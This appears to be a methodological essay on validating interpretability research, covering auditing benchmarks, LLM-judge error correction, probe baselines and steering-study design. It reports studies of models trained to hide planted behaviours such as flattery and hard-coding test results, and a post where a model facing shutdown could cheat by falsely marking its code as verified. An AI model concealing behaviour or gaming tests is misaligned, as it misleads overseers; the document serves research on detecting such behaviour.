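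In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours rather than one, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and inventing citations. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, using two ways of training each behaviour and two ways of training the model to hide it. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and ended every run with ten guesses, and a judge decided whether any guess described the planted behaviour.

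With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which generated many varied text-completion prompts, raised this to 58.0%, while SAEs from Goodfire helped little overall. SAEs helped in one case, where models were trained on documents about their opposition to AI regulation and given the weaker training to conceal it. The agent found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs with SAEs and 1 of 16 without, although with other tools it did so in 14 or 15.

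A tool can score low in this benchmark even when it finds relevant evidence. One planted behaviour was cheating on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never tested for the cheating. The success rate therefore depends on both the tool and its user, so researchers who want to evaluate the features alone should score them separately.

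The result for honesty steering is the most relevant to claims about deception features. The agent succeeded in 22.3% of runs with honesty steering, a lower rate than without it. Steering towards honesty often made the models confess to misconduct that nobody had trained into them, and the agent then followed false leads. A researcher who didn't know what had been trained into the models could easily have believed those confessions.

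### Models with a known circuit

Planting a behaviour in a model determines what the model does, but not how it does it. To test claims about mechanism, researchers need a model with a known circuit, the set of components and connections that carries out a computation. *Tracr* (2023) provides this by translating a short program directly into the weights of a transformer. The resulting models are very unlike trained ones because most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition, the problem that SAEs are meant to solve.

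In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) used training to get more natural weights while keeping the circuit known. They assigned each step of a program to a component of a new network. During training, they replaced that component's activation with its value on another input, and penalized the network if its output didn't change as the program's would. They also swapped the activations of components outside the circuit, and penalized any change in the output. Without this second penalty, components outside the circuit ended up affecting the output. The collection has 86 models, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the Mary and John task.

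Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these models to compare methods of finding circuits. A method that removes connections one at a time and measures the effect did well. A faster method that estimates the effects from gradients did poorly, but using integrated gradients made it about as good as direct removal. Attribution has the same weakness where the loss is almost flat. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models, possibly because they had trained the models to make no errors. The way they planted the circuits may therefore partly explain the faster method's poor result.

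Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs, because each of their models performs only one task and has too few features for superposition. They also note that the known circuits may not be entirely correct. Replacing a component's activation with its average had an effect only inside the circuit, but setting it to zero also had effects outside. However, researchers already consider setting activations to zero unreliable.

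### From known cases to unknown ones

Researchers use all these controls to support a conclusion about a case where they do not know the answer. The argument has the following steps:

1. The method gives the right answer in the known cases.
2. The unknown case resembles the known ones in whatever determines whether the method works.
3. The method gives a positive result in the unknown case.
4. The unknown case therefore probably has the property in question.

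More known cases can strengthen the first premise, and the third is an observation. The conclusion also depends on how likely the property was to begin with. In terms of odds,

$$\text{odds after a positive result} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{hit rate}}{\text{false alarm rate}}$$

Suppose a method finds 80% of planted behaviours with a false alarm rate of 10%, and before testing a natural model, a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance it has the behaviour. If the method works equally well on natural models, a positive result multiplies the odds by 8 and raises that chance to 67%. If its hit rate on natural models is only 50% and its false alarm rate is 30%, the same result raises the chance to only 29%.

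There are good reasons to doubt that premise. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training, and 22.2% for models trained on example conversations with the stronger kind, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. If the success rate depends this much on how a behaviour was planted, it could be different again for a behaviour acquired naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a finding by Minder and colleagues that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations, which may make planted behaviours easier to find.

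The same technique can give different results on close copies of a model. In the original auditing-game model, prompting the model to continue a description of an assistant's strange behaviour revealed information about the reward-model biases in 11.4% of samples. In the replication, the same technique almost never worked.

There is some evidence that InterpBench's circuits resemble those in normally trained networks. One InterpBench model had a weight distribution much like that of a normally trained network, and circuit-finding methods had more similar effects on InterpBench and normal models than on Tracr and normal models. But this evidence supports a resemblance only to other tiny networks that perform a single task.

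Gupta and colleagues suggest using the benchmark to argue only that a method that fails on these small models will not give faithful results on large ones. This does not assume that success carries over, but it does assume that the small models are easier in every relevant way. Their small gradients are a counterexample, because a method could fail because of them and still work on a network with larger gradients.

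Researchers can make the second premise more plausible by planting the same behaviour in several ways and checking whether a method tuned on some of them works on the others. They can also look for known answers that nobody planted for the test. For example, Kaiser and Enderby tested their probe on a model's denials of knowing about fraud or hacking, which the model had learned to make in its ordinary training.

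### Questions without a known answer

No control with a known answer exists for subjective experience. A positive case would be a model known to have experiences, and a negative case would be one known to lack them, but nobody can independently establish either. A developer can train a model to claim or deny experiences, but this does not establish whether what the model reports is true. Humans are an accepted positive case, but researchers cannot suppress the same SAE features in a human brain.

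Some other questions about the model itself have known answers. In concept injection, the experimenter knows which concept was injected, which made the mismatch test possible. The *AuditBench* models are closer to Berg and colleagues' experiment, because they are versions of the same Llama model and were trained to deny something true about themselves.

A researcher could suppress the deception features in these models and ask each one about its planted behaviour and about the 13 that nobody planted in it. If admissions become more common only for the planted behaviour, suppression leads to more honest answers about at least some behaviours that the model was trained to deny. If they become more common for all the behaviours, suppression produces confessions whether or not they are true, as honesty steering often did. Llama was trained to play a fictional model called PRISM-4, so suppressing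 features for roleplay might remove the planted behaviour itself. The researcher would have to check that the model still behaves as planted while its features are suppressed.

A clean positive result would support Berg and colleagues' assumption that these features are related to honest self-description. Applying that result to claims of consciousness would still require the second premise of the argument above, which is especially weak for such claims. A model trained to flatter and to deny flattering can represent the fact that it flatters, but it may have no information about whether it has experiences. If so, even a perfectly candid answer would show only what the model represents as true about itself.

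## Reporting classifiers in full

Researchers can also use known answers to check the tools that score an experiment. A steering study often has two kinds of classifier, which can be described with the same few statistics. A judge classifies the model's output, for example as flattering or frank. A detector classifies the model's activations, and can be a probe or a single feature with a threshold. Judge errors distort the measured effect of steering, while detector errors distort claims about the model's internal state.

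### Measuring errors

Suppose people label 200 answers, 100 as flattering and 100 as frank, and a judge labels the same answers without seeing theirs. The result is a confusion matrix:

| | Judge says flattering | Judge says frank |
|---|---|---|
| People say flattering | 95 | 5 |
| People say frank | 10 | 90 |

Sensitivity, also called the hit rate, is the share of flattering answers that the judge labels as flattering, here 95%. Specificity is the share of frank answers that the judge labels as frank, here 90%, so the false alarm rate is 10%. Precision is the share of the judge's "flattering" labels that are correct, here 95 out of 105, or about 90%.

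Precision depends on how common flattery is. If only 2.4% of answers were flattering, a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a precision of 19%, meaning most of its "flattering" labels would be wrong. Accuracy would be even less informative, because a judge that labeled every answer frank would be right 97.6% of the time.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what two raters would reach by chance:

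$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each rater assigned the same number of each label at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. In the table, $p_o$ is 0.925 and $p_e$ is 0.5, so kappa is 0.85. If 2.4% of the answers were flattering, the same judge would have a kappa of 0.29, so a paper that reports kappa should also report the category counts.

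Some classifiers give a score instead of a label. AUROC measures how well the score separates positive cases, with scores $s^+$, from negative ones, with scores $s^-$:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-)$$

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. It does not depend on how common positive cases are or where the researcher sets the threshold, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but does not show how a detector would perform in use.

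### What to publish about a judge

A reader who wants to check a judge needs the following:

| What to publish | Why |
|---|---|
| The exact model version and sampling settings | Two models can label the same answers differently |
| The full prompt, including any examples | Small changes can move the line between categories |
| Every category and its definition | Merging categories can change the reported rate |
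| Counts in every category and condition, before exclusions | Readers can recompute the rate with another denominator |
| Agreement with human raters in each condition | Steering can change how often the judge is wrong |

Berg and colleagues, for example, printed the instructions for their yes-or-no judge but did not name the model.

*Emotion steering moves cheat*, a forum post about a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, shows how much the choice of judge can matter. The model was told that it had failed a coding task seven times and would be shut down if it failed again. It could cheat, for instance by setting a variable that falsely marked its solution as verified. Two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, judged whether it had cheated. They disagreed on 28 of 100 answers, for a kappa of 0.44. Two runs of Sonnet with different example answers in the prompt agreed even less,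 with a kappa of 0.35 on 876 answers.

The judges also labelled how the model talked about the task. When the author suppressed a direction that predicted cheating, the share of answers that Sonnet labelled as fixated on the goal fell from 93% to 0% in one scenario. Opus labelled 100% of the same answers that way both with and without suppression, so the author would have reported a large effect if Sonnet had been the only judge.

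The post has one author and covers one small model, and an automated filter on the forum LessWrong rejected it under a rule against text written with language models. Its exact figures therefore deserve little weight. But the disagreement over goal fixation doesn't depend on the author's interpretation, and anyone can repeat the check by giving the same answers to a second judge.

Comparing an LLM judge with people is a better test of its accuracy than comparing it with another judge. Agreement between two judges is not evidence that either is right, since both may mistake a warm tone for flattery. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a finding by Tan and colleagues that judges' accuracy ranged from near chance to about 80%. People disagree too, so a study should have at least two people label some of the same answers and also report their agreement with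 each other.

### Exclusions and denominators

Strong steering often makes a model write nonsense, and researchers usually exclude those outputs. Suppose a steered model produces 100 outputs, of which 20 are coherent, and 10 of those are yes answers. The yes rate is 50% of the coherent outputs or 10% of all outputs. Both figures are correct, but the first doesn't reflect how often steering made the model incoherent.

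Excluding incoherent outputs can make steering appear to increase yes answers when it doesn't. Suppose the unsteered model gave 10 yeses and 90 noes, and steering turned 80 of the noes into gibberish but changed nothing else. The rate of yeses among coherent outputs would rise from 10% to 50%. Researchers can guard against this by also reporting the rate with all the excluded outputs counted as noes, and again with all of them counted as yeses. Here those rates would be 10% and 90%, a range wide enough to show that the result depends on the exclusions.

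The grading scheme in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, the concept-injection study by Lederman and Mahowald, is a good example of open reporting. They print the full prompt for their judge, Claude 3 Haiku, which first places each answer in one of five categories:

| Category | Meaning | Counted in the rates? |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent | Describes mental states coherently | Yes |
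| Denies introspection | Denies having thoughts or being able to introspect | Yes |
| Garbled | Repetitive or broken text | No |
| Off topic | Does not answer the question | No |
| Hallucination | Mentions things that are not in the question | No |

Keeping the denials is important because a response denying that there are any thoughts to detect is in effect a "no". Excluding those responses would have raised the detection rate.

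They also plot the share of coherent answers at each layer and strength, so readers can see where the rates are based on few answers. They kept only strengths with at least 5% coherent answers at every layer. With 821 concepts, a layer at that minimum would contribute about 41 coherent answers, which might not be typical of what the model would otherwise have said.

Another of their filters kept only strengths at which the detection rate was at least 25% at the best layer. For Llama, the two filters kept four of the nine strengths. Selecting strengths by their results raises the average detection rate, so the average describes Llama only at strengths where the effect appears. They state the rule and show the weaker strengths in an appendix, so readers can correct for the selection.

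In later parts of the prompt, the judge must decide whether the model claims to detect a thought and whether it names the right concept. The judge sees the injected concept and is told to be "VERY lenient", accepting anything in the same semantic neighbourhood, so "hamburger" counts as correct for "food". Qwen's most common wrong guess was "apple", which the judge could therefore accept whenever the injected concept was "lemon" or "banana". Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge that the judge is sometimes too permissive, and in one experiment they searched for the concept word itself instead. Scoring the same answers against randomly reassigned concepts would also show how many matches the lenient rule produces by chance.

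### Correcting for the judge's errors

If a judge's error rates are known, a researcher can estimate the true rate of a behaviour from the observed one. Write $\theta$ for the true rate of flattery. The judge's "flattering" labels consist of hits and false alarms:

$$\text{observed} = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

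The Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests, adjusts an observed rate for a classifier's sensitivity and specificity. If a judge detects flattering answers with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, an observed rate of 12% becomes $0.02/0.85$, or 2.4%. The correction is large because the judge would label about 10% of answers as flattering even if none were.

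The correction is very sensitive to the specificity. If the true specificity were 0.88, the corrected rate would be zero. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, therefore include the uncertainty about the judge in the variance of the estimate:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

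Here $p$ is the observed rate among $n$ answers, $q_1$ is the sensitivity and $q_0$ is the specificity. To measure sensitivity and specificity, people labelled $m_1$ answers as flattering and $m_0$ as frank. With 200 judged answers and 100 labelled answers of each kind, the 95% interval around 2.4% runs from 0 to about 11%. Judging a million answers would still leave a margin of about 7 points, because nearly all the uncertainty would come from the 100 frank answers used to measure specificity.

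Labelling a higher proportion of frank answers reduces the margin. In this example, the allocation rule that Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive gives about ten frank answers for every flattering one, which would reduce the margin from 7 points to about 5 with the same 200 labels.

However, people could label 200 randomly chosen answers and count the flattering ones directly. At a true rate of 2.4%, the margin of error would be only about 2 points. A corrected judge beats direct counting only if it is accurate enough and the behaviour is common enough. For a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, even when the true rate is 50%.

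Lee, Zeng and colleagues compared seven recent judge models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough to beat counting the same number of human labels directly, although stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Whether a judge is accurate enough therefore depends on the task as well as the model. For a rare behaviour, it may be best to have people read a few hundred answers.

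### When steering changes the judge's errors

The correction assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the new answers as on the labelled ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that, under this assumption, it still works if flattery becomes more or less common. But steering can easily change the judge's sensitivity and specificity. For example, a model steered with a warmth feature may write frank criticism in an affectionate tone, which is harder to tell apart from flattery than plain criticism is.

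Suppose 2.4% of answers are flattering with or without steering, but steering lowers the judge's specificity from 0.90 to 0.75. The observed rate of flattery then rises from 12% to about 27%. Correcting the 27% with the error rates measured on unsteered answers gives an estimate of 20%. The apparent increase is 17 points after correction, compared with 15 points before, even though steering changed only the judge's errors.

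Fiedler found this kind of failure when comparing two models instead of two steering conditions. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, and two judges decided which answers were correct. Both judges were much worse at judging Gemma's answers. Youden's $J$ is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and is zero for a judge that guesses. One judge's $J$ was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma.

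The table gives estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points:

| | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | -12.7 | -11.5 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | -33.0 | -21.8 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | -0.2 (-63.5 to +52.8) | -6.6 (-64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++ | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

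Correcting with shared error rates made an already wrong result much worse, because dividing by a small $J$ amplifies any mismatch in the rates. The corrected confidence intervals excluded zero for both judges. Measuring the rates separately for each model removed this false confidence but left the intervals too wide to be useful.

PPI++ starts from people's labels for a sample of the model's own answers and uses the judge only to adjust them:

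$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y}_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar{Y}_{\text{labelled}}$ is the rate based on human labels, and the two $\hat p$ terms are the judge's rates on the unlabelled test answers and on the labelled sample. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks when the judge is poor, so the estimate relies more on the human labels. It got the direction right in biology but overestimated the difference.

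Checking for a difference in error rates is not enough either. On mathematics questions, the judges' $J$ did not differ significantly between the models, and the true difference was 0.3 points. The shared correction still gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

Errors could be smaller in a steering study, because steering one model may change its style less than switching models does. But the arithmetic is the same, so a study needs human labels from every condition, including the random controls, and should use separate error rates or PPI++ for each. If $J$ is low in any condition, Fiedler recommends weakening the claim instead of looking for a more favourable estimator.

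### Thresholds and base rates for detectors

A detector needs a threshold to turn its scores into yes-or-no predictions. If researchers pick the threshold that works best on the test data, the reported accuracy will be too high, so they should choose it using separate examples. The report should give the sensitivity and specificity at that threshold, along with AUROC.

Precision depends on the base rate. If a deception detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, about 95% of its alarms will be correct on a balanced test set, but only about 15% will be correct when 1% of answers are deceptive.

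Steering causes a further problem for probes. If the researcher adds $\alpha v$ to the activations at the layer where the probe reads them, the probe's score, $w \cdot h + b$, becomes

$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) + b = (w \cdot h + b) + \alpha\,(w \cdot v)$$

The last term, $\alpha (w \cdot v)$, is present whether or not the model has processed the change. With $\alpha = 8$ and $w \cdot v = 0.5$, it raises the log-odds by 4 and moves the probe's output from 50% to 98%. A researcher who reads a truth probe while steering deception features could mistake this shift for a change in what the model represents as true. At the steered layer, the researcher can subtract the term. At later layers, part of the added vector usually remains, so the researcher should also test the probe on questions with known answers under the same steering.

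The width of an AUROC's confidence interval depends mainly on the number of examples in the rarer class. An AUROC of 0.80 measured on 50 positive and 50 negative examples has a 95% interval of roughly 0.71 to 0.89. With the same total split into 10 positive and 90 negative examples, the interval widens to about 0.63 to 0.97. Answers to the same prompt are not independent, so the researcher should resample whole prompts when calculating the interval.

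### Simple baselines

A high AUROC may only mean that the task is easy. If flattering answers contain more exclamation marks than other answers, counting punctuation could detect them almost as well as an SAE feature. A study should therefore report results for at least a classifier based on the text alone and an ordinary probe on the raw activations, both using the same training and test examples as the feature.

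*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni and colleagues, tested whether SAE features improve probing in situations where they might be expected to help, including scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test texts that differ from the training texts. Probes on SAE features did better than ordinary probes on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary probes did not reliably improve performance.

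Its results also show why one dataset is not enough. On one dataset, all nine scores in the table lie between 0.991 and 1.000, so no method can do much better than another. On another dataset, they range from 0.551 to 0.856. A researcher who reported only the first dataset could claim near-perfect detection with almost any method.

A feature that predicts less well than an ordinary probe can still be worth studying if it suggests a concept that nobody thought to label. But a paper that claims a feature detects deception well should show that the feature outperforms an ordinary probe.

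### Conditions absent from training

Detectors can also succeed by recognizing the experimental condition. *Emotion steering moves cheat* trained probes on the activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether the model would go on to cheat. The data came from 17 conditions, which combined different ways of cheating with different kinds of emotion steering. The results depended on how the author separated the training and test examples:

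| Examples held out for testing | AUROC across layers |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of the answers | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| One of three batches of data | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| One whole condition | 0.49 to 0.52 |

The author concludes that the probe had mostly learned to identify the condition. Cheating rates varied from 0% to 56% between conditions, so this was useful information. Suppose a model never cheats in one condition and cheats half of the time in another, with equally many answers in each. A probe that recognizes only the condition gives every answer in the second a higher score. All the positive cases are in the second condition, along with a third of the negative ones, so the AUROC is

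$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.83$$

The probe has no information about which individual answers contain cheating, yet its AUROC is close to the values in the first row.

The post calls the first test "within-cell", meaning within a condition, but its explanation makes sense only if the test mixed conditions. If the probe separated cheating from honest answers within a single condition, information about the condition could not have helped. In that case, the model might represent the coming decision differently in each condition. Reporting the AUROC for each condition would distinguish the two explanations. Under either explanation, the probe cannot be used to detect cheating in a new situation.

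A researcher studying flattery could train a detector on poems and test it on business plans, or train it on some steering directions and test it on others. Holding out random answers only tests whether the detector works on answers similar to those it was trained on.

### Three probes for one question

The first version of Kaiser and Enderby's study of sentience claims, *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (January 2026), shows how the choice of detector can affect a conclusion. It trained three kinds of truth probe on questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises:

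- Logistic regression is the usual kind of probe.
- Mass-mean probing uses the direction from the average activation for "no" questions to the average for "yes" questions.
- TTPD, short for Training of Truth and Polarity Direction, also learns a direction for whether a question is negated, because negated and ordinary questions may form different clusters.

On held-out questions, logistic regression was almost perfectly accurate, while the other two probes reached about 90%. The three differed more on 51 general questions about sentience. For questions such as "Is it true that you are conscious?", all three mostly agreed with the denials given by Alibaba's Qwen3-32b. When the questions were negated, the model still denied sentience and logistic regression still agreed. The other two probes gave average probabilities below 0.5 that the model was *not* sentient. Taken alone, that result could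 suggest that the denials were false.

Kaiser and Enderby decided which probe to trust by telling the model always to answer yes, which should change its answers but not what it represents as true. The mass-mean probe's probability that the model was sentient rose from about 0.15 to 0.77, so that probe was largely following the output. The logistic regression probe's probability also rose but stayed below 0.35. They therefore relied on logistic regression in the rest of the study, but reported the results of all three probes.

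This is a good reason to prefer it, but the reported accuracy is probably somewhat too high. They trained a probe at every layer, then used the same held-out questions to choose the most accurate layer and to report its accuracy. If 64 layers all had a true accuracy of 90% and the test had 200 questions, the best would score about 95% by luck if the layers' errors were independent. Errors at neighbouring layers are similar, so the bias is likely to be smaller. Reporting accuracy on a third set of questions, used only once, would remove this bias.

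Their training data also contained three copies of each question with different instructions. A random split could put copies of the same question in both the training and the held-out set. As a stronger check, they trained the probe on unrelated questions about subjects such as animals and cities. The average probability for Qwen's own sentience fell only from 0.09 to 0.08, so the result did not depend on the particular training questions.

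The probe's outputs averaged 0.09 across the 51 questions, with a standard deviation of 0.28, almost exactly what would result if every output were 0 or 1. The outputs therefore seem to have been a confident yes for about five questions and a confident no for the rest, rather than slight uncertainty about every question. Publishing the result for each question makes this pattern visible, which the average alone does not.

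When asked about senses other than sight, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b attributed experiences of hearing, touch, smell and taste to itself with an average probability of 0.71, although it has none of these senses. The probe's output matched exactly. The reasoning text of some models suggests that they sometimes took "you" to mean the user. If so, the probe may have correctly detected a belief about the user that the researcher would have recorded as a belief about the model. Accuracy on other questions cannot reveal this mistake, so someone has to read a sample of the reasoning or answers.

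### A worked report

Suppose a researcher steers a flattery feature while a model comments on bad poems, and compares it with no steering and with 20 random features. Each condition produces 400 answers. The report names the judge's version and settings and prints its prompt, which has categories for flattering, frank, garbled and off-topic answers. To measure the judge's errors, people also label extra coherent answers from each condition, beyond the 400, until they have 100 flattering and 100 frank ones:

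| | No steering | Flattery feature | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers generated | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Garbled / off topic | 4 / 6 | 85 / 15 | 30 / 10 |
| Judged flattering | 78 | 150 | 90 |
| Judged frank | 312 | 150 | 270 |
| Flattering, share of coherent answers | 20% | 50% | 25% |
| Flattering, share of all answers | 19.5% | 37.5% | 22.5% |
| Share of all answers if every excluded one were flattering | 22% | 62.5% | 32.5% |
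| Judge's sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Kappa with human labels | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Corrected share of coherent answers (95% interval) | 18% (11–24%) | 43% (32–54%) | 21% (13–28%) |

The uncorrected effect of steering is 30 points among coherent answers. Correcting for the judge's error rates, measured separately in each condition, reduces it to 25 points, with an interval from 13 to 38. Using the unsteered error rates for both conditions would have given a corrected effect of 35 points, because the judge gives more false alarms on steered answers. The exclusions do not explain the result, since the judged rate would still rise from 22% to 37.5% even if every excluded answer were frank under steering and flattering without it.

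The corrected effect is 22 points compared with the random features, with an interval from 9 to 35. That interval treats all 400 random-feature answers as independent, so the researcher should also report the rate for each of the 20 features.

The researcher also wants to know whether the feature detects flattery in unsteered answers. The next table compares it with an ordinary probe and a count of exclamation marks, using 100 flattering and 100 frank answers in each test. The thresholds come from a separate set of comments on poems:

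| | Flattery feature | Probe on activations | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on new poems | 0.81 (0.75–0.87) | 0.90 (0.86–0.94) | 0.78 (0.72–0.84) |
| AUROC on business plans | 0.72 (0.65–0.79) | 0.74 (0.67–0.81) | 0.55 (0.47–0.63) |
| Sensitivity on business plans | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Specificity on business plans | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Precision if 18% of answers are flattering | 35% | 34% | 21% |

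On poems, the feature detects flattery barely better than a count of exclamation marks does. On business plans, the count's accuracy falls almost to chance while the feature keeps some of its accuracy, so the feature responds to more than punctuation. It is still a poor detector, since about two thirds of the business plan answers it flagged would not be flattering. The researcher can report that steering the feature increases flattery about poems, but should not use the feature's activation to decide whether a particular answer is flattering.

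## Designing a study that combines the practices

Berg and colleagues left open whether suppressing the "deception" features makes Llama more honest about itself. To test this, a researcher could keep their self-referential prompt, question about consciousness and features. The researcher could then add an unsteered condition, features selected in other ways, random features and two more kinds of question.

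### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis is that the model is insincere when it denies being conscious, and that suppressing the features makes its answers more honest. At least four other explanations also predict that suppressing them will increase claims of consciousness, so the researcher needs conditions in which the hypothesis and these explanations predict different results.

In the new design, the researcher steers every feature, real or random, while the model answers three kinds of question. The target question is "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" The absurd questions keep this wording but replace consciousness with, for instance, hunger. The known-answer questions are about facts the model normally gets right, and they come with an instruction to answer falsely. All three kinds come after the self-referential prompt.

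| Explanation | Target question | Absurd questions | Facts the model should lie about | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater honesty | more yes | no extra change | mostly true answers | little effect |
| Yes-bias | more yes | more yes | more yes, true or not | smaller effect |
| Loss of confidence | towards 50% | towards 50% | towards 50% true | possibly the same effect |
| General disturbance | more yes | unclear | unclear | the same effect |
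| Weaker trained denials | more yes | no extra change | no change | little effect |

The true answer should be yes for half of the factual questions. A model that follows the instruction to lie starts with near 0% true answers, and a yes-bias or a loss of confidence could raise that share to 50% at most. Only a share clearly above 50% is evidence of honesty, and the researcher still has to check that suppression doesn't just make the model ignore instructions.

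Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have already combined two of these controls. They asked control questions, and they also replaced the concept vector with random noise of the same length. The noise produced almost no shift towards "yes".

### Selecting features on one set of prompts

The researcher writes 20 prompts that ask the model in different ways to attend to its own processing, and sets 10 of them aside for the test. The factual questions are split in the same way. On the exploration half, three methods each supply five features:

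- A label search for deception and roleplay reproduces the original choice. It needs no prompts.
- The difference in activation compares lies with honest answers to the factual questions.
- Attribution compares yes answers with no answers to the target question.

Attribution selects features that seem to affect the consciousness answer, so it would be unsurprising if steering them changed that answer. The factual questions are a more informative test of these features. Features selected on lies were not chosen for their effect on the consciousness answer, so the consciousness question is the more informative test for them.

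The researcher should skip any feature whose direction is close to one already on the list, because otherwise five features could amount to one.

The researcher also uses the exploration prompts to set the steering strength, for example to the highest at which 90% of answers are coherent, and applies the same rule to random features. They also use these prompts to find absurd questions whose unsteered logit differences lie on either side of the target's, and to improve the judge's instructions. The researcher can try anything at this stage, as long as they keep count of what they tried.

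The test prompts can be used for only one run. *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of whether language models represent a choice before making it, froze its predictors and thresholds and then ran its test once, on 293 pairs. Three of the planned comparisons failed, and the paper reports the prediction as not met. Later analyses of the exploratory data suggested a difference between chosen and unchosen options. The paper leaves this as a hypothesis, because testing it would require a new set of comparable pairs.

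### Decisions to make before the test

Before using the test prompts, the researcher writes down the judge's categories and how each one counts. Suppose that under suppression, 40 of 100 answers are yes, 30 are no and 30 are undecided, such as "there is awareness here, but I can't tell whether it is mine". The rate of yes answers is 40% if the undecided answers count as no, 57% if the researcher leaves them out and 70% if they count as yes. Each rule is defensible, so the researcher has to choose one before seeing the results.

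The researcher also names one main comparison. Results for amplification, each selection method and single features remain secondary, even if they are striking.

A study also needs a rule for interpreting null results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes equivalence bounds in advance, which set the range of effects it will treat as negligible. If the whole confidence interval lies inside that range, the study has evidence of no meaningful effect. If the interval includes zero but extends beyond the range, the result is inconclusive. The paper also compares two samples from one unchanged model, where the true difference is zero. A steering study can do the same by running its unsteered condition twice.

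A null result can also come from a bug. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026), a preregistered study of a transcription tool, includes an audit to confirm that the manipulation took place. In a steering study, the researcher can record the activations at the steered layer with and without steering and check that they differ by exactly $\alpha v$.

### The interaction contrast

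The main comparison uses the interaction contrast. With $p_T$ and $p_C$ for the shares of yes answers to the target and control questions, it is

$$I = \left(p_T^{\text{steered}} - p_T^{\text{unsteered}}\right) - \left(p_C^{\text{steered}} - p_C^{\text{unsteered}}\right)$$

If steering raises the target from 30% to 70% and the control from 20% to 40%, the contrast is 40 − 20 = 20 points. All four rates have sampling error, and the errors add up. With $n$ independent trials in each cell, the 95% margin is

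$$1.96\sqrt{\sum_{\text{4 cells}} \frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For rates near 50% and 50 trials per cell, the 95% margin of error on the contrast is $1.96\sqrt{4 \times 0.25/50} \approx 0.28$, or 28 points either way. In the example it is about 25 points, so a 20-point contrast would be compatible with no effect. Reducing the margin to 10 points requires about 384 trials per cell, or more than 1,500 in all.

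The main comparison should use logit differences, with the average $x$ in each cell replacing $p$, because rates near zero can hide a yes-bias. Every trial then contributes a number instead of a yes or no. If $x$ has a standard deviation of 2 across trials (an invented figure), 50 trials per cell give a margin of error of about 1.1. By comparison, moving a rate from 30% to 96% takes a shift of roughly 4. The researcher should still report the judged rates, since the logit difference covers only the first word and a model can say "yes" and then take it back.

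### More trials or more features

Fifty trials with one feature give a good estimate of what that feature does, but they count as only one observation about "deception features" in general. Berg and colleagues' very small p-value comes from 100 trials with one set of features, so it shows that the result would recur with those features but doesn't show whether it would recur with others that have similar labels.

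Psychologists have known this problem since the 1970s as the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024), which applies it to claims about GPT-4, gives the example of a task on which people may do better with nouns than with verbs. A result for one selection of nouns and verbs may not hold for another. If the analysis ignores the variation between stimuli, adding participants pushes the false positive rate towards 100%, according to work by Judd and colleagues cited in *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019). The paper adds that this matters even when the stimuli aren't a random sample, as long as the researcher could have chosen others, which is plainly true of features.

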